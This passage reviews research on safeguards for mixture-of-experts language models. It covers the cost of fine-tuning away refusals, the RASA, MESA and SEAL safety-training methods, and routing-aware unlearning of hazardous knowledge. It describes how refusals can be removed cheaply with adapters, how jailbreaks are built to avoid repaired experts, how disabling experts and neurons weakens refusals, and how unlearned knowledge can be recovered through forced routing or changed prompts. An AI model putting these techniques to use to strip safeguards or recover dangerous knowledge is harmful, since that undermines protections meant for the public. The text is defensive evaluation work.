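Fine-tuning a sparse model takes as much memory as fine-tuning a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but much less computation. Standard training of every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the direction in which to change it, and 12 for the values the optimiser stores. Experts need this memory even when they are idle. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that routed experts hold 32.2 billion of the 35.9 billion parameters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training all 35.9 billion would take 574 GB.

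Adapters avoid most of this. The common kind, called LoRA, freezes a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is an $m$-by-$r$ matrix and $A$ is $r$-by-$n$, so the adapter has $r(m+n)$ parameters instead of $mn$. Each routed expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B consists of three 2,048-by-512 matrices. With $r$ = 8, adapters for all 10,240 experts have 629 million parameters in total, about 2% as many as the experts themselves. Training the adapters takes 10 GB of memory, plus 72 GB to hold the frozen model at 16 bits per parameter. *From Experts to Sub-experts* (2026) describes a method that trains only selected parts of experts, and so trains substantially fewer parameters than the standard methods the paper compares it with.

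The next table gives estimates of the compute needed to train on 10 million tokens. The mixed data in Kim and colleagues' experiments would come to about that many if each example averaged 600 tokens and was used three times in training. The chip-hours are for Nvidia H100s, assuming 30% utilisation. The dense model is about as capable as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, according to the earlier estimate.

| Model | Memory to train every parameter | Memory for frozen four-bit weights | Arithmetic (FLOP) | Chip-hours |
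|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 14 billion | 224 GB | 7 GB | 8.4 × 10^17 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 560 GB | 18 GB | 1.8 × 10^17 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 2.9 × 10^18 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 6.2 × 10^18 | 5.8 |

The small sparse model needs two and a half times the memory of a dense model of similar ability, but only about a fifth of the arithmetic. Training every parameter of Kimi K3 would take at least 560 chips with 80 GB each for memory alone. Few people can assemble and program such a cluster, so K3's size protects it from full fine-tuning by amateurs.

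It offers much less protection against adapters. The frozen four-bit weights fit on about 18 such chips, though working memory requires more, and Kimi already recommends at least 64 accelerators just to run the model. At $3 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost $192 an hour. Even at a tenth of the assumed utilisation, the run would finish in under an hour. These rough figures leave out failed attempts and the work of setting up the software, but they fit Casper and colleagues' remark that tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Schreiber and Goldstein, two university researchers, trained adapters for a 671-billion-parameter model several times in one study.

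Hosted training lowers the barrier further because the provider supplies the memory. It also returns some control to the provider, who can screen the data, apply a routing penalty and refuse to serve the result. The provider loses that control if customers can download their adapters.

The fine-tuning also has to be paid for only once, because anyone who removes a model's refusals can upload the changed version for others to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Wallace and colleagues cite one built on a very large sparse model, Perplexity's "uncensored" version of DeepSeek-R1. A model's size therefore protects it mainly against people who could not have run it anyway.

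### Whether sparse models are easier to undo

Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to a direct comparison, although they measured emergent misalignment rather than loss of refusals. They gave 12 open models the same kind of adapter training, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and compared the results on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored in two runs with different random seeds. It includes only the five models that had a significant result in at least one run.

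| Model | Design | Total / active parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671 / 37 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671 / 37 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235 / 22 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 / 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30 / 3 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

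Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both are large and sparse. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to size because the effect correlated with total parameters. Their data cannot separate the effects of size and sparsity, because every open model they tested with more than 70 billion parameters is sparse. The dense Llama model shifted more on average than the sparse Qwen3-235B, which has over three times as many parameters. Another sparse model, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant effect in either run.

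Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Rim and colleagues in which small sparse models lost less safety than dense ones after harmless fine-tuning. *Output Dilution* (2026) predicts the opposite for moral judgements. It found that sparse models encode the relevant features very faintly in the output of their experts, so a small absolute change from an adapter could be a large relative one. The paper proposes testing this on OLMoE but does not do so.

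Sparse and dense models both lose most of their refusals after fine-tuning on modest amounts of harmful data, and the evidence does not show that sparse models lose them more easily. Fine-tuning also shifts a sparse model's routing, and a provider can use that shift to detect and limit the damage. It is not yet known whether the shift causes the damage. Running the protocol above on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-14B, with 1,000 harmful requests and several training budgets, would take a few hundred chip-hours and settle much of the question. Until then, a reviewer should assume that users can remove the refusals of any open-weight model, sparse or dense, and judge its release by what the model can do without them.

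## Training safeguards into the router and the experts

Before releasing a sparse model, a developer can choose which parts of it learn to refuse. Ordinary safety training updates every parameter on examples of refusals, so the training algorithm determines which parts learn to refuse. Three methods published in 2026 each target different parts of the model.

### When safety training only changes the route

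Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe the "alignment shortcut", a fault that a dense model cannot have. When a jailbreak works because its tokens go to experts that never learned to refuse, training can either correct those experts or adjust the router to send the jailbreaks in the training data to experts that already refuse. Both changes reduce attack success, but the router shortcut leaves the first group of experts uncorrected, so a new jailbreak may still reach them.

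An evaluator can check for the shortcut by using the forced-routing test from the previous section to route jailbreaks in the safety-trained model to the same experts that the original model used. If the model stops refusing under the old routing, its refusals depended on the new routing.

Liang and colleagues did this on OLMoE with three kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentages of harmless answers, including those for RASA, their own training method.

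| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (altered text) | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

The old routing lowered the ordinarily trained model's score by 38 to 46 points and Mixtral's by about 40. But OLMoE kept between a quarter and a half of its improvement, so ordinary training had corrected some experts too.

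The test also favours RASA because RASA trains experts while holding the routing fixed. Ordinary training adapts experts and routers to each other, so restoring the old routing afterwards might damage everything the model does. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test on harmless questions. If accuracy on those also falls, the mismatch between experts and routing could explain the lost refusals.

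### Repairing the experts that jailbreaks reach

RASA pairs each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. It then repeats the following steps for three rounds:

1. For each expert, subtract how often it runs on the plain requests from how often it runs on the jailbreaks, and select the experts with the largest differences.
2. Freeze the routers and train only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks.
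3. Freeze the experts and train the routers until jailbreaks follow, on average, the same routes as plain requests.

Liang and colleagues call the selected experts safety-critical, but step 1 shows only that jailbreaks use them more, not that refusals depend on them.

After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless answers at least 98% of the time and Qwen3-30B-A3B 100% of the time, up from less than 10%. With SafeMoE's routing penalty, Qwen's answers were harmless only 8% to 13% of the time, though that penalty is designed to preserve refusals during fine-tuning rather than add new ones. RASA lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by two points and didn't change its MMLU score. However, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary training raised that rate to between 50% and 97%.

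Protection did not carry over reliably to other jailbreaks. Qwen trained only against Persuasion gave no harmless answers to FlipAttack and 6% to DeepInception.

To show that the selected experts matter, Liang and colleagues reset them to their original parameters in the trained OLMoE. The share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they reset random experts. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because RASA had changed only the selected experts, so resetting random ones mostly changed nothing. Training random experts blocked the target jailbreak just as well, but the model then refused 22 to 72 percentage points more of the harmless questions. It seems that many different sets of experts can learn to refuse, and that the choice of experts mainly affects how many harmless questions the model also refuses.

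The repair was also less targeted than its description suggests. Over a whole training run on OLMoE, RASA selected 234 to 265 different experts, and 86% to 96% of them were in the first four layers. RASA therefore trained at least 200 of the 256 experts in those layers. The paper describes this as repairing 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but it is closer to retraining the first four layers.

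Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, give another reason to doubt that usage identifies the experts behind refusals. They ranked the experts in five models both by how much more the model used them on harmful prompts than on harmless ones and by loss sensitivity, the measure Siddiky had used on Mixtral. Disabling experts from the sensitivity ranking reduced refusals more in 24 of 25 comparisons. In OLMoE, disabling 21 of them cut refusals from 34 to 9 out of 100, while disabling 21 from the usage ranking increased refusals.

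Usage may still be good enough for choosing which experts to train. Liang and colleagues also tried ranking experts by gradients, and the resulting model's share of harmless answers was within two percentage points of RASA's. Zhang and colleagues trained experts to comply with harmful requests, and had more success when they chose the experts by routing differences than by gradients.

### Spreading refusal over more experts

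Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, treat concentration itself as the fault. If only a few experts can refuse, an attacker needs only to avoid or disable those. MESA gives the job to other experts as follows:

1. Run 500 safety examples and 500 general ones through the model and rank the experts by use.
2. Give each expert a cost for taking on safety training, based on its rank.
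3. Use optimal transport, a method for moving quantities at the lowest total cost, to shift usage towards cheap experts without straying far from the original pattern. Select the 10% or 15% of experts with the highest resulting values.
4. Train those experts on safe answers. At the same time, train the routers to send safety prompts towards low-cost experts and to treat general prompts as they did before.

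With $f$ for the rank as a percentage, from 0 for the most used expert to 100 for the least used, the cost is

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sun and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which gives experts at about rank 27 the lowest penalty. The penalty for the most used expert is twice that minimum, and the penalty at rank 80 is over five times the minimum. They found that heavily used safety experts had little room to improve and that training rarely used ones damaged general ability. Their proof of the second finding assumes that the loss surface gets steeper around rarely used experts fast enough to outweigh their rarity.

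The table compares MESA with ordinary fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same training data. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreaks, MBPP+ tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak, safe answers | GSM8K | MBPP+ | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None added | 43.4 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
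| | Ordinary | 77.7 | 16.2 | 34.4 | 30.8 |
| | GRPO | 44.1 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 24.2 |
| | MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 45.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None added | 75.3 | 96.7 | 75.6 | 54.0 |
| | Ordinary | 95.0 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| | GRPO | 94.4 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 52.0 |
| | MESA | 97.7 | 96.4 | 69.4 | 49.5 |

MESA had a clear lead on the DeepSeek model. On Qwen, GRPO came within about three points of MESA on safety and lost less ability on MBPP+ and GPQA. MESA scored higher on HumanEval, another programming test (94.5% compared with 88.4%). Sun and colleagues report no test of whether the models refuse harmless requests, so some of MESA's safety gain could come from over-refusal.

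The routing targets in step 4 seem important for preserving ability. Qwen scored 91% on a mathematics test with them, but only 52% when Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and routers without them. Training the routers alone was not enough for safety, since it raised DeepSeek's WildJailbreak score only to 60%.

### Using the shared experts

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) adds safety adapters to the shared experts, which routing cannot bypass. It freezes the rest of the model and trains the adapters on 41,251 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using direct preference optimisation to make the safe answer in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. The adapters can then be merged into the model, so they add no computation when it runs. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, they have 19.7 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model's total. A variant, SEAL++, also penalises changes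 to neurons that already respond strongly to harmful prompts.

The argument relies on shared experts always running. It doesn't require neurons linked to refusals to be concentrated in those experts already, and in all four models tested, shared experts had a lower density of these neurons than routed experts.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered before and after SEAL. For the last column, Meng and colleagues switched off the routed experts' safety-related neurons.

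| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Plain requests, routed neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

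Each model's average ability score fell by less than a point before any neurons were switched off. SEAL works well against plain harmful requests, but many jailbreaks still succeed, and training on 300 harmful examples still undoes most of the protection. Like MESA, it has no reported over-refusal test.

SEAL made the attack on routed neurons more successful in Qwen3.5, the newest design of the four. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the model's small shared expert, which has 512 neurons per layer compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE, and suggest using its size to predict how well SEAL will work. Their results support this only partly, because Qwen1.5-MoE has the largest shared experts but the smallest relative improvement against both plain requests and jailbreaks.

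### Whether to concentrate or spread the safeguards

The three methods differ less than their descriptions suggest. MESA argues against concentrating safeguards in experts that the router may skip, but this does not apply to shared experts, which are always active. RASA is described as "repairing" a few experts and MESA as "spreading" safety, but both report training 10% to 15% of the experts. They choose different experts, and both also constrain the routers.

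MESA's premise is uncertain too. *GateBreaker* (2025) found that safety is spread unevenly across many experts and suggests that a dedicated safety expert may not exist. If so, much of the spreading of safety across experts happens without MESA.

Training shared and routed experts together has some experimental support. On Qwen1.5-MoE, Meng and colleagues trained the shared experts, a few high-scoring routed experts, or both, and then switched off safety-related neurons in both kinds of expert. The model answered 16.6% of plain harmful requests after shared training alone, about 26% after routed training alone and 4.8% after both. But with no neurons switched off, it answered 61.8% of jailbreaks after both kinds of training, compared with 56.5% after shared training alone. The routed training followed RASA only loosely, because it covered just the top three or ten experts and did not constrain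 the routers.

No study has compared all three methods on one model. SEAL needs shared experts, so it cannot run on RASA's three test models (OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B) or on gpt-oss-20b, which have none. SEAL's four models all have shared experts, as do the DeepSeek models from V2 to V4, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and one version of Google's Gemma 4. MESA covers one model with shared experts and one without.

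The published scores for RASA and MESA are not comparable, even on the model they share, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before any extra training, Liang and colleagues found that 9% of the model's answers to persuasion jailbreaks were harmless, while Sun and colleagues found that 84% to 93% of its answers to jailbreaks from the same source were safe. The two teams used different judges and sets of requests.

All three methods also start from a finished chat model and leave attention unchanged. A developer could instead mix safety data into the main post-training, which might avoid some of the damage that ordinary training did in these experiments. According to *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), nobody had yet measured how much of the refusal signal comes from the experts and how much from attention and other parts.

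### Attacks designed with the method in mind

Only RASA has been tested against an attack designed to exploit its mechanism, and RASA's own developers designed that attack. The attack searches for text to append to a harmful request that makes the model comply while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA. Attacks through long conversations worked better. When cooperating AI agents planned the dialogue, only 20% of answers from OLMoE with RASA were harmless, compared with 45% to 55% from a version trained on such dialogues.

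Sun and colleagues tested MESA with an existing attack that tries alternative routes token by token. The attack never succeeded against MESA on the DeepSeek model, but it never succeeded against ordinary fine-tuning either, so the result does not show that spreading helped. The result also contrasts with the 60% success rate above, although the models and attacks differ. When they disabled the five or ten experts most active on safety prompts, MESA usually held up better than the original model, but an attacker who knew the design could disable far more.

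Meng and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that SEAL protects the shared experts and therefore targets the routed ones. They did not test an attacker who exploits how SEAL trains the shared experts, which anyone with the weights can easily locate.

No outside team appears to have attacked any of the three methods. Zhang and colleagues did attack SafeMoE, retraining selected experts in Qwen3 while SafeMoE's penalty held the routing steady, and the model still gave harmful answers to 53.5% of requests. The results for the three methods will therefore probably worsen once outsiders attack them.

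The recommendations below combine the measured results with the mechanisms, and a developer should test any combination on the actual model, including for over-refusal.

| Threat | Model with shared experts | Model without shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| Known single-turn jailbreaks | MESA; SEAL as a cheap addition if tests show a gain | RASA or MESA, with GRPO as a baseline |
| Prompts designed to avoid certain experts | Train shared and routed experts and constrain the routers (untested as a set) | RASA, on evidence from one small model |
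| Planned multi-turn attacks | None is sufficient; add filters and monitoring | None is sufficient; RASA trained on dialogues helps somewhat |
| Customers' fine-tuning on a hosted service | SEAL before release, a routing penalty during training and a test afterwards | A routing penalty during training and a test afterwards |
| Disabling of neurons or experts in downloaded weights | Train both kinds of expert, then test with routed neurons off | MESA, tested with far more than ten experts off |
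| Harmful fine-tuning of downloaded weights | None is sufficient; decide on release by capability | None is sufficient; decide on release by capability |

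## Removing knowledge from a trained sparse model

Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so a developer may want to remove the dangerous knowledge itself before release. Researchers designed the standard unlearning methods for dense models. On a sparse model, these methods can lower the score on a knowledge test to chance partly by changing which experts run. Some of the knowledge then stays in experts that the router no longer selects, and the unlearning damages unrelated experts.

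### The task and the standard methods

The developer supplies two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, such as papers on pathogens, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the retain set. Checking this directly would mean training such a model from scratch, so researchers rely on test scores. For hazardous knowledge, they want WMDP accuracy to fall to 25%, the score for guessing, while MMLU accuracy stays the same.

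Most methods minimise a sum of two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on keeping other abilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

Gradient ascent updates the model to raise its loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep damaging a model that already fails every question. Plain gradient ascent has no retain term. Gradient difference adds one, usually ordinary training on the retain set.

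Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget texts as answers to avoid. Its forget term is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to a text, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta r)$. At the start $r$ is 0 and the factor is 1, so the two methods take the same step. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor has dropped to 0.24 by the time $r$ reaches −20. The push fades as the text becomes less likely, which makes a collapse less likely too.

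RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the hidden state $h$ at one chosen layer:

$$\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the hidden state for forget texts $x_f$ towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second keeps the hidden state for retain texts $x_r$ close to its value $h_0$ in the original model. Later layers then receive noise when someone asks about the removed subject. Those layers may still hold the relevant facts, but they no longer get the input needed to retrieve them.

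### False unlearning in a toy layer

In the toy layer from the first section, four experts score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so experts 1 and 3 run, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the token ends a four-choice question about a toxin and only expert 3 holds the answer. Its output is worth 10 points to the correct option, so after weighting the layer adds 2.7. If the other three options stay at zero, the model gives the correct one a probability of

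$$\frac{e^{2.7}}{e^{2.7}+3}\approx0.83$$

Gradient ascent can reduce this probability in two ways. It can change expert 3's matrices until they stop producing the answer, which is what the developer wants, or it can lower expert 3's router score. As that score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the expert's gate weight shrinks to 0.18 and the probability drops to 67%. Just below 0.5, expert 2 replaces expert 3. Expert 2 contains no knowledge about toxins, so the probability immediately falls to 25%, the same as for a model whose knowledge had been removed. Expert 3 may be unchanged, so anyone who makes it run again can restore the probability to 83%.

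Real training does some of both. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gradients for the routers than for the experts, which favours changing the route.

The swap also shifts the damage to expert 2. An expert that does not run receives no gradient, so the remaining forgetting steps change expert 2 instead of expert 3. If expert 2 normally handles French verbs, the model's French gets worse. The model can also get worse on ordinary text, because the router uses the same row of weights to score expert 3 on every text and may stop sending it texts that need it.

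Even if the router is frozen, changes in earlier layers can alter its scores, as with fine-tuning. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) and the router's rows for the four experts are (2, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (−1, 0), which gives the scores above. If unlearning changes an earlier layer so that the hidden state becomes (1, 0), the scores become 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and −1.0. Expert 2 again replaces expert 3, although the router has not changed.

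### Evidence from real models

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, were the first to diagnose this fault, which they call "fake unlearning". They applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two sparse models and two dense ones, and the sparse models usually lost much more general ability than the dense ones. As gradient ascent continued, the experts that ran on the forget set overlapped less and less with those that ran on it before unlearning, even with the routers frozen. The table shows accuracy in percent after gradient ascent on different parts of the sparse models.

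| Parts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP-Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Routers and experts | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |

The third row is the most informative, because training left every expert unchanged. Any hacking knowledge in the experts is therefore still there, yet both models score about as well as guessing on WMDP. The MMLU scores are a reason for some caution. They are around 30%, which is close to guessing across all subjects, and a broken model would fail WMDP even if it still contained the hacking knowledge.

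Zhu and colleagues measured how much routing shifted on the retain set. For each text, they divided the number of experts that ran both before and after unlearning by the number that ran at either time. After RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this routing stability was 0.43, meaning about five of the eight experts stayed the same. Freezing the routers raised it only to 0.57, or about six of eight, and MMLU accuracy was 32%, compared with 35% without freezing.

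Jin and colleagues found smaller losses when they ran RMU on three newer sparse models, using lower learning rates than Zhu and colleagues and changing only three layers. MMLU scores fell by less than a point on two models and by two to four points on the third. Part of the damage in the earlier studies therefore probably came from the training settings rather than sparsity.

### Three ways to limit the damage

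SEUF confines unlearning to one expert. It runs a sample of the forget set through the model, averages each expert's gate weight over the tokens, and picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model. It then trains only that expert and its router weights, about 0.06% of the parameters in the two smaller models. An "anchor" term in the loss penalises the router for giving weight to any other expert in that layer.

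The anchor may matter less than its purpose suggests. In a test of removing facts about famous people from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU with the anchor and 54.4% without it, and it failed all the forget questions both times. Most of the benefit in that test came from leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

GRIP lets every expert change and constrains the routers instead. With $\Delta w_j$ for the change to expert $j$'s router row and $x_i$ for a hidden state from the retain set, it requires

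$$\Delta w_j\cdot x_i=0\ \text{ if expert } j \text{ ran on } x_i,\qquad \Delta w_j\cdot x_i\le\tau_{ij}\ \text{ if it did not}$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the distance between the expert's score and the lowest score that got an expert picked. If the toy token came from the retain set, experts 1 and 3 would have to keep their scores, while expert 2's could rise by up to 0.5 and expert 4's by up to 2.0.

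To meet the first condition, GRIP removes the part of each proposed change that lies along those hidden states. Suppose training would change expert 3's row by (−0.8, 0.2), which would lower its score on (1, 1) by 0.6. GRIP turns this change into (−0.5, 0.5), and the score stays at 1.0. Training takes 1.71 times as long. A faster version, which takes 1.21 times as long, runs unlearning without this constraint and then recalculates each router to reproduce the old scores on the retain set.

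GRIP constrains routing only on the retain set, so it does not fully prevent the rerouting shortcut. On a hazardous question with a hidden state of (1, 0), the permitted change still lowers expert 3's score by 0.5. Zhu and colleagues reply that the shared router rows limit this rerouting. When they also constrained routing on the forget set, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell only to 31%, compared with 24% under normal GRIP.

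Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, locate a different weakness, in the retain term. If an expert runs on a share $p_f$ of forget tokens and $p_r$ of retain tokens, gradient difference gives it a gradient of

$$-p_f\,\bar g_f+\lambda\,p_r\,\bar g_r$$

where $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$ are averages over the tokens that arrive. Take an expert that runs on 20% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens. With $\lambda$ = 1 and gradients of similar size, the pressure to forget is ten times the protection. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 would balance this expert, but an expert that both sets use equally would then hardly forget anything.

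The TRACE method trains only the experts that run unusually often on the forget set, and gives extra weight to the retain tokens that pass through them. In the example, a weight of 10 would turn the 2% into an effective 20%. A penalty keeps the weights near 1, so the match is only partial in practice. The reweighting added 5% to training time in one test. Most of the improvement comes from choosing the experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this choice raised MMLU from 23.0% to 57.3%, and the reweighting added less than a point. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the reweighting added two points.

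All three studies report results for Qwen1.5-MoE, in percent.

| Tested by | Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | None | 41.9 | 59.8 |
| | RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 |
| | RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | RMU | 28 | 38 |
| | RMU with SEUF | 25 | 53 |
| | RMU with GRIP | 25 | 61 |
| | RMU with GRIP's later correction | 27 | 63 |
| Xie and colleagues | None | 42.4 | 59.5 |
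| | Gradient difference | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| | SEUF | 25.5 | 49.2 |
| | TRACE | 27.5 | 58.2 |

GRIP and TRACE both keep more general ability than SEUF, but the table isn't enough to rank them against each other. GRIP's MMLU scores are higher than those the other two groups measured for the unmodified model, so its test set-up probably produces higher scores. The model also started only 17 points above guessing on WMDP-Cyber, which leaves little room for unlearning to lower its score. Biology is a harder test of unlearning, and TRACE lowered the same model's score on it from 65.4% to 26.6%.

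Results on larger models are similar. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 70% on MMLU before unlearning, and 35% after RMU, 58% after SEUF and 65% after GRIP. Its WMDP-Cyber score was 24% to 26% after each method. On Mixtral, SEUF lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 52.3% to 26.1% and the MMLU score from 68.9% to 63.6%. Xie and colleagues tested removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Qwen3-30B-A3B. TRACE cut the score on questions about the books from 45.8 to 10.7. The score on related material that the model was meant to retain rose from 62.5 to 66.0, because the method trains on such material.

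### Whether one expert is enough

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works best when limited to a single expert. They used gradient ascent on different sets of experts to lower DeepSeek-V2-Lite's WMDP-Cyber score to about 25%. MMLU was 51.0% after training one expert, 46.5% after training the top six in a single layer, and 25.7% after training the top six from different layers. Adding shared experts also reduced MMLU, to 35.5%. They attribute these losses to gradients in different layers interfering with one another and to the general knowledge in shared experts.

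Their own routing counts suggest that the knowledge is spread across many experts. In each layer, roughly six to nine of the 64 experts handled most of the forget tokens, or about 150 to 230 experts across the 26 sparse layers. Xie and colleagues also find several heavily used experts in each of their models, and argue that SEUF has to train its one expert so heavily that general ability suffers.

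To test this, Zhu and colleagues varied the routing constraint and the number of experts separately, using RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows how many points the WMDP score regained when they made the model use its original experts again.

| Routing constraint | Experts trained | MMLU (%) | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEUF's penalty | One | 58 | 8 |
| SEUF's penalty | All that run | 47 | 7 |
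| GRIP | One | 60 | 7 |
| GRIP | All that run | 65 | 3 |

Training more experts left less to recover, but only when GRIP held the routing steady. Under SEUF's weaker penalty, it mostly cost general ability.

The two camps are partly measuring different things. Zhuang and colleagues ask how much ability survives once the test score is low, and one expert can certainly lower a score, because a spoiled hidden state passes through every later layer. They even report that RMU on a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite took WMDP-Cyber to 27.2%, below the 28.6% for the expert that SEUF chose. A random expert is unlikely to hold the knowledge, so a low score there more plausibly reflects disruption than deletion. (On Qwen1.5-MoE the chosen expert did work far better, with 25.4% compared with 35.1%.)

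Their comparison of one expert with six also used gradient ascent, which has no retain term to protect the extra experts. TRACE trains many experts with such protection and still keeps more ability than SEUF. This result and the earlier trivia experiments, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 17 experts per question, make it more likely that hazardous knowledge sits in several experts. A developer should assume that unlearning only one expert leaves some of that knowledge behind, although a difference of four or five recovered points on one model is weak direct evidence.

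### Checks that expose false unlearning

A low WMDP score right after unlearning can result from true forgetting, a change in which experts the router selects, or general damage to the model. Testing on MMLU detects most general damage. The other checks require both the original and the unlearned weights, which the developer has.

The check that takes the least work is to compare routing before and after unlearning, on both the forget set and the retain set. GRIP's stability figures of 0.94 to 1.00 cover only the retain set, so they show that ordinary text is still routed to the same experts, but not that hazardous questions are. A large shift on the forget set is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove false unlearning, since the experts no longer used for those questions may have changed too.

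The forced-routing test described in the section on fine-tuning is a more direct check. Evaluators apply it to the hazardous questions on which the unlearned model and the original pick different experts, then subtract the unlearned model's normal score from its score under the original routing.

Zhu and colleagues tested forced routing on WMDP. It raised accuracy from 26% to 37% after unconstrained unlearning, from 25% to 33% with SEUF and from 24% to 27% with GRIP. They describe the difference as the share of forgotten questions recovered, but it is a rise in percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer relative of the model they used, scores 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber before any unlearning. If their model started near that level, forced routing recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to unconstrained unlearning, so rerouting would account for a substantial part of the loss but not most of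 it.

The check can also miss knowledge, because an intact expert may fail on a hidden state that unlearning has altered. A control on harmless MMLU questions would show how much this mismatch reduces accuracy, as in the jailbreak tests of the previous section. The check matters most for GRIP's more efficient version, because its unlearning runs without constraints, but the published figures cover only the version that constrains routing during training.

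Evaluators should also try different prompts. After unconstrained unlearning, putting five worked examples before each question raised the score from 26% to 38%, and rewriting the question as a poem raised it to 37%. An attacker could therefore recover as much of the removed knowledge by changing the prompt as by controlling the routers. With GRIP, the same two methods gave scores of 28% and 29%, close to the 27% and 28% for a dense model after unlearning.

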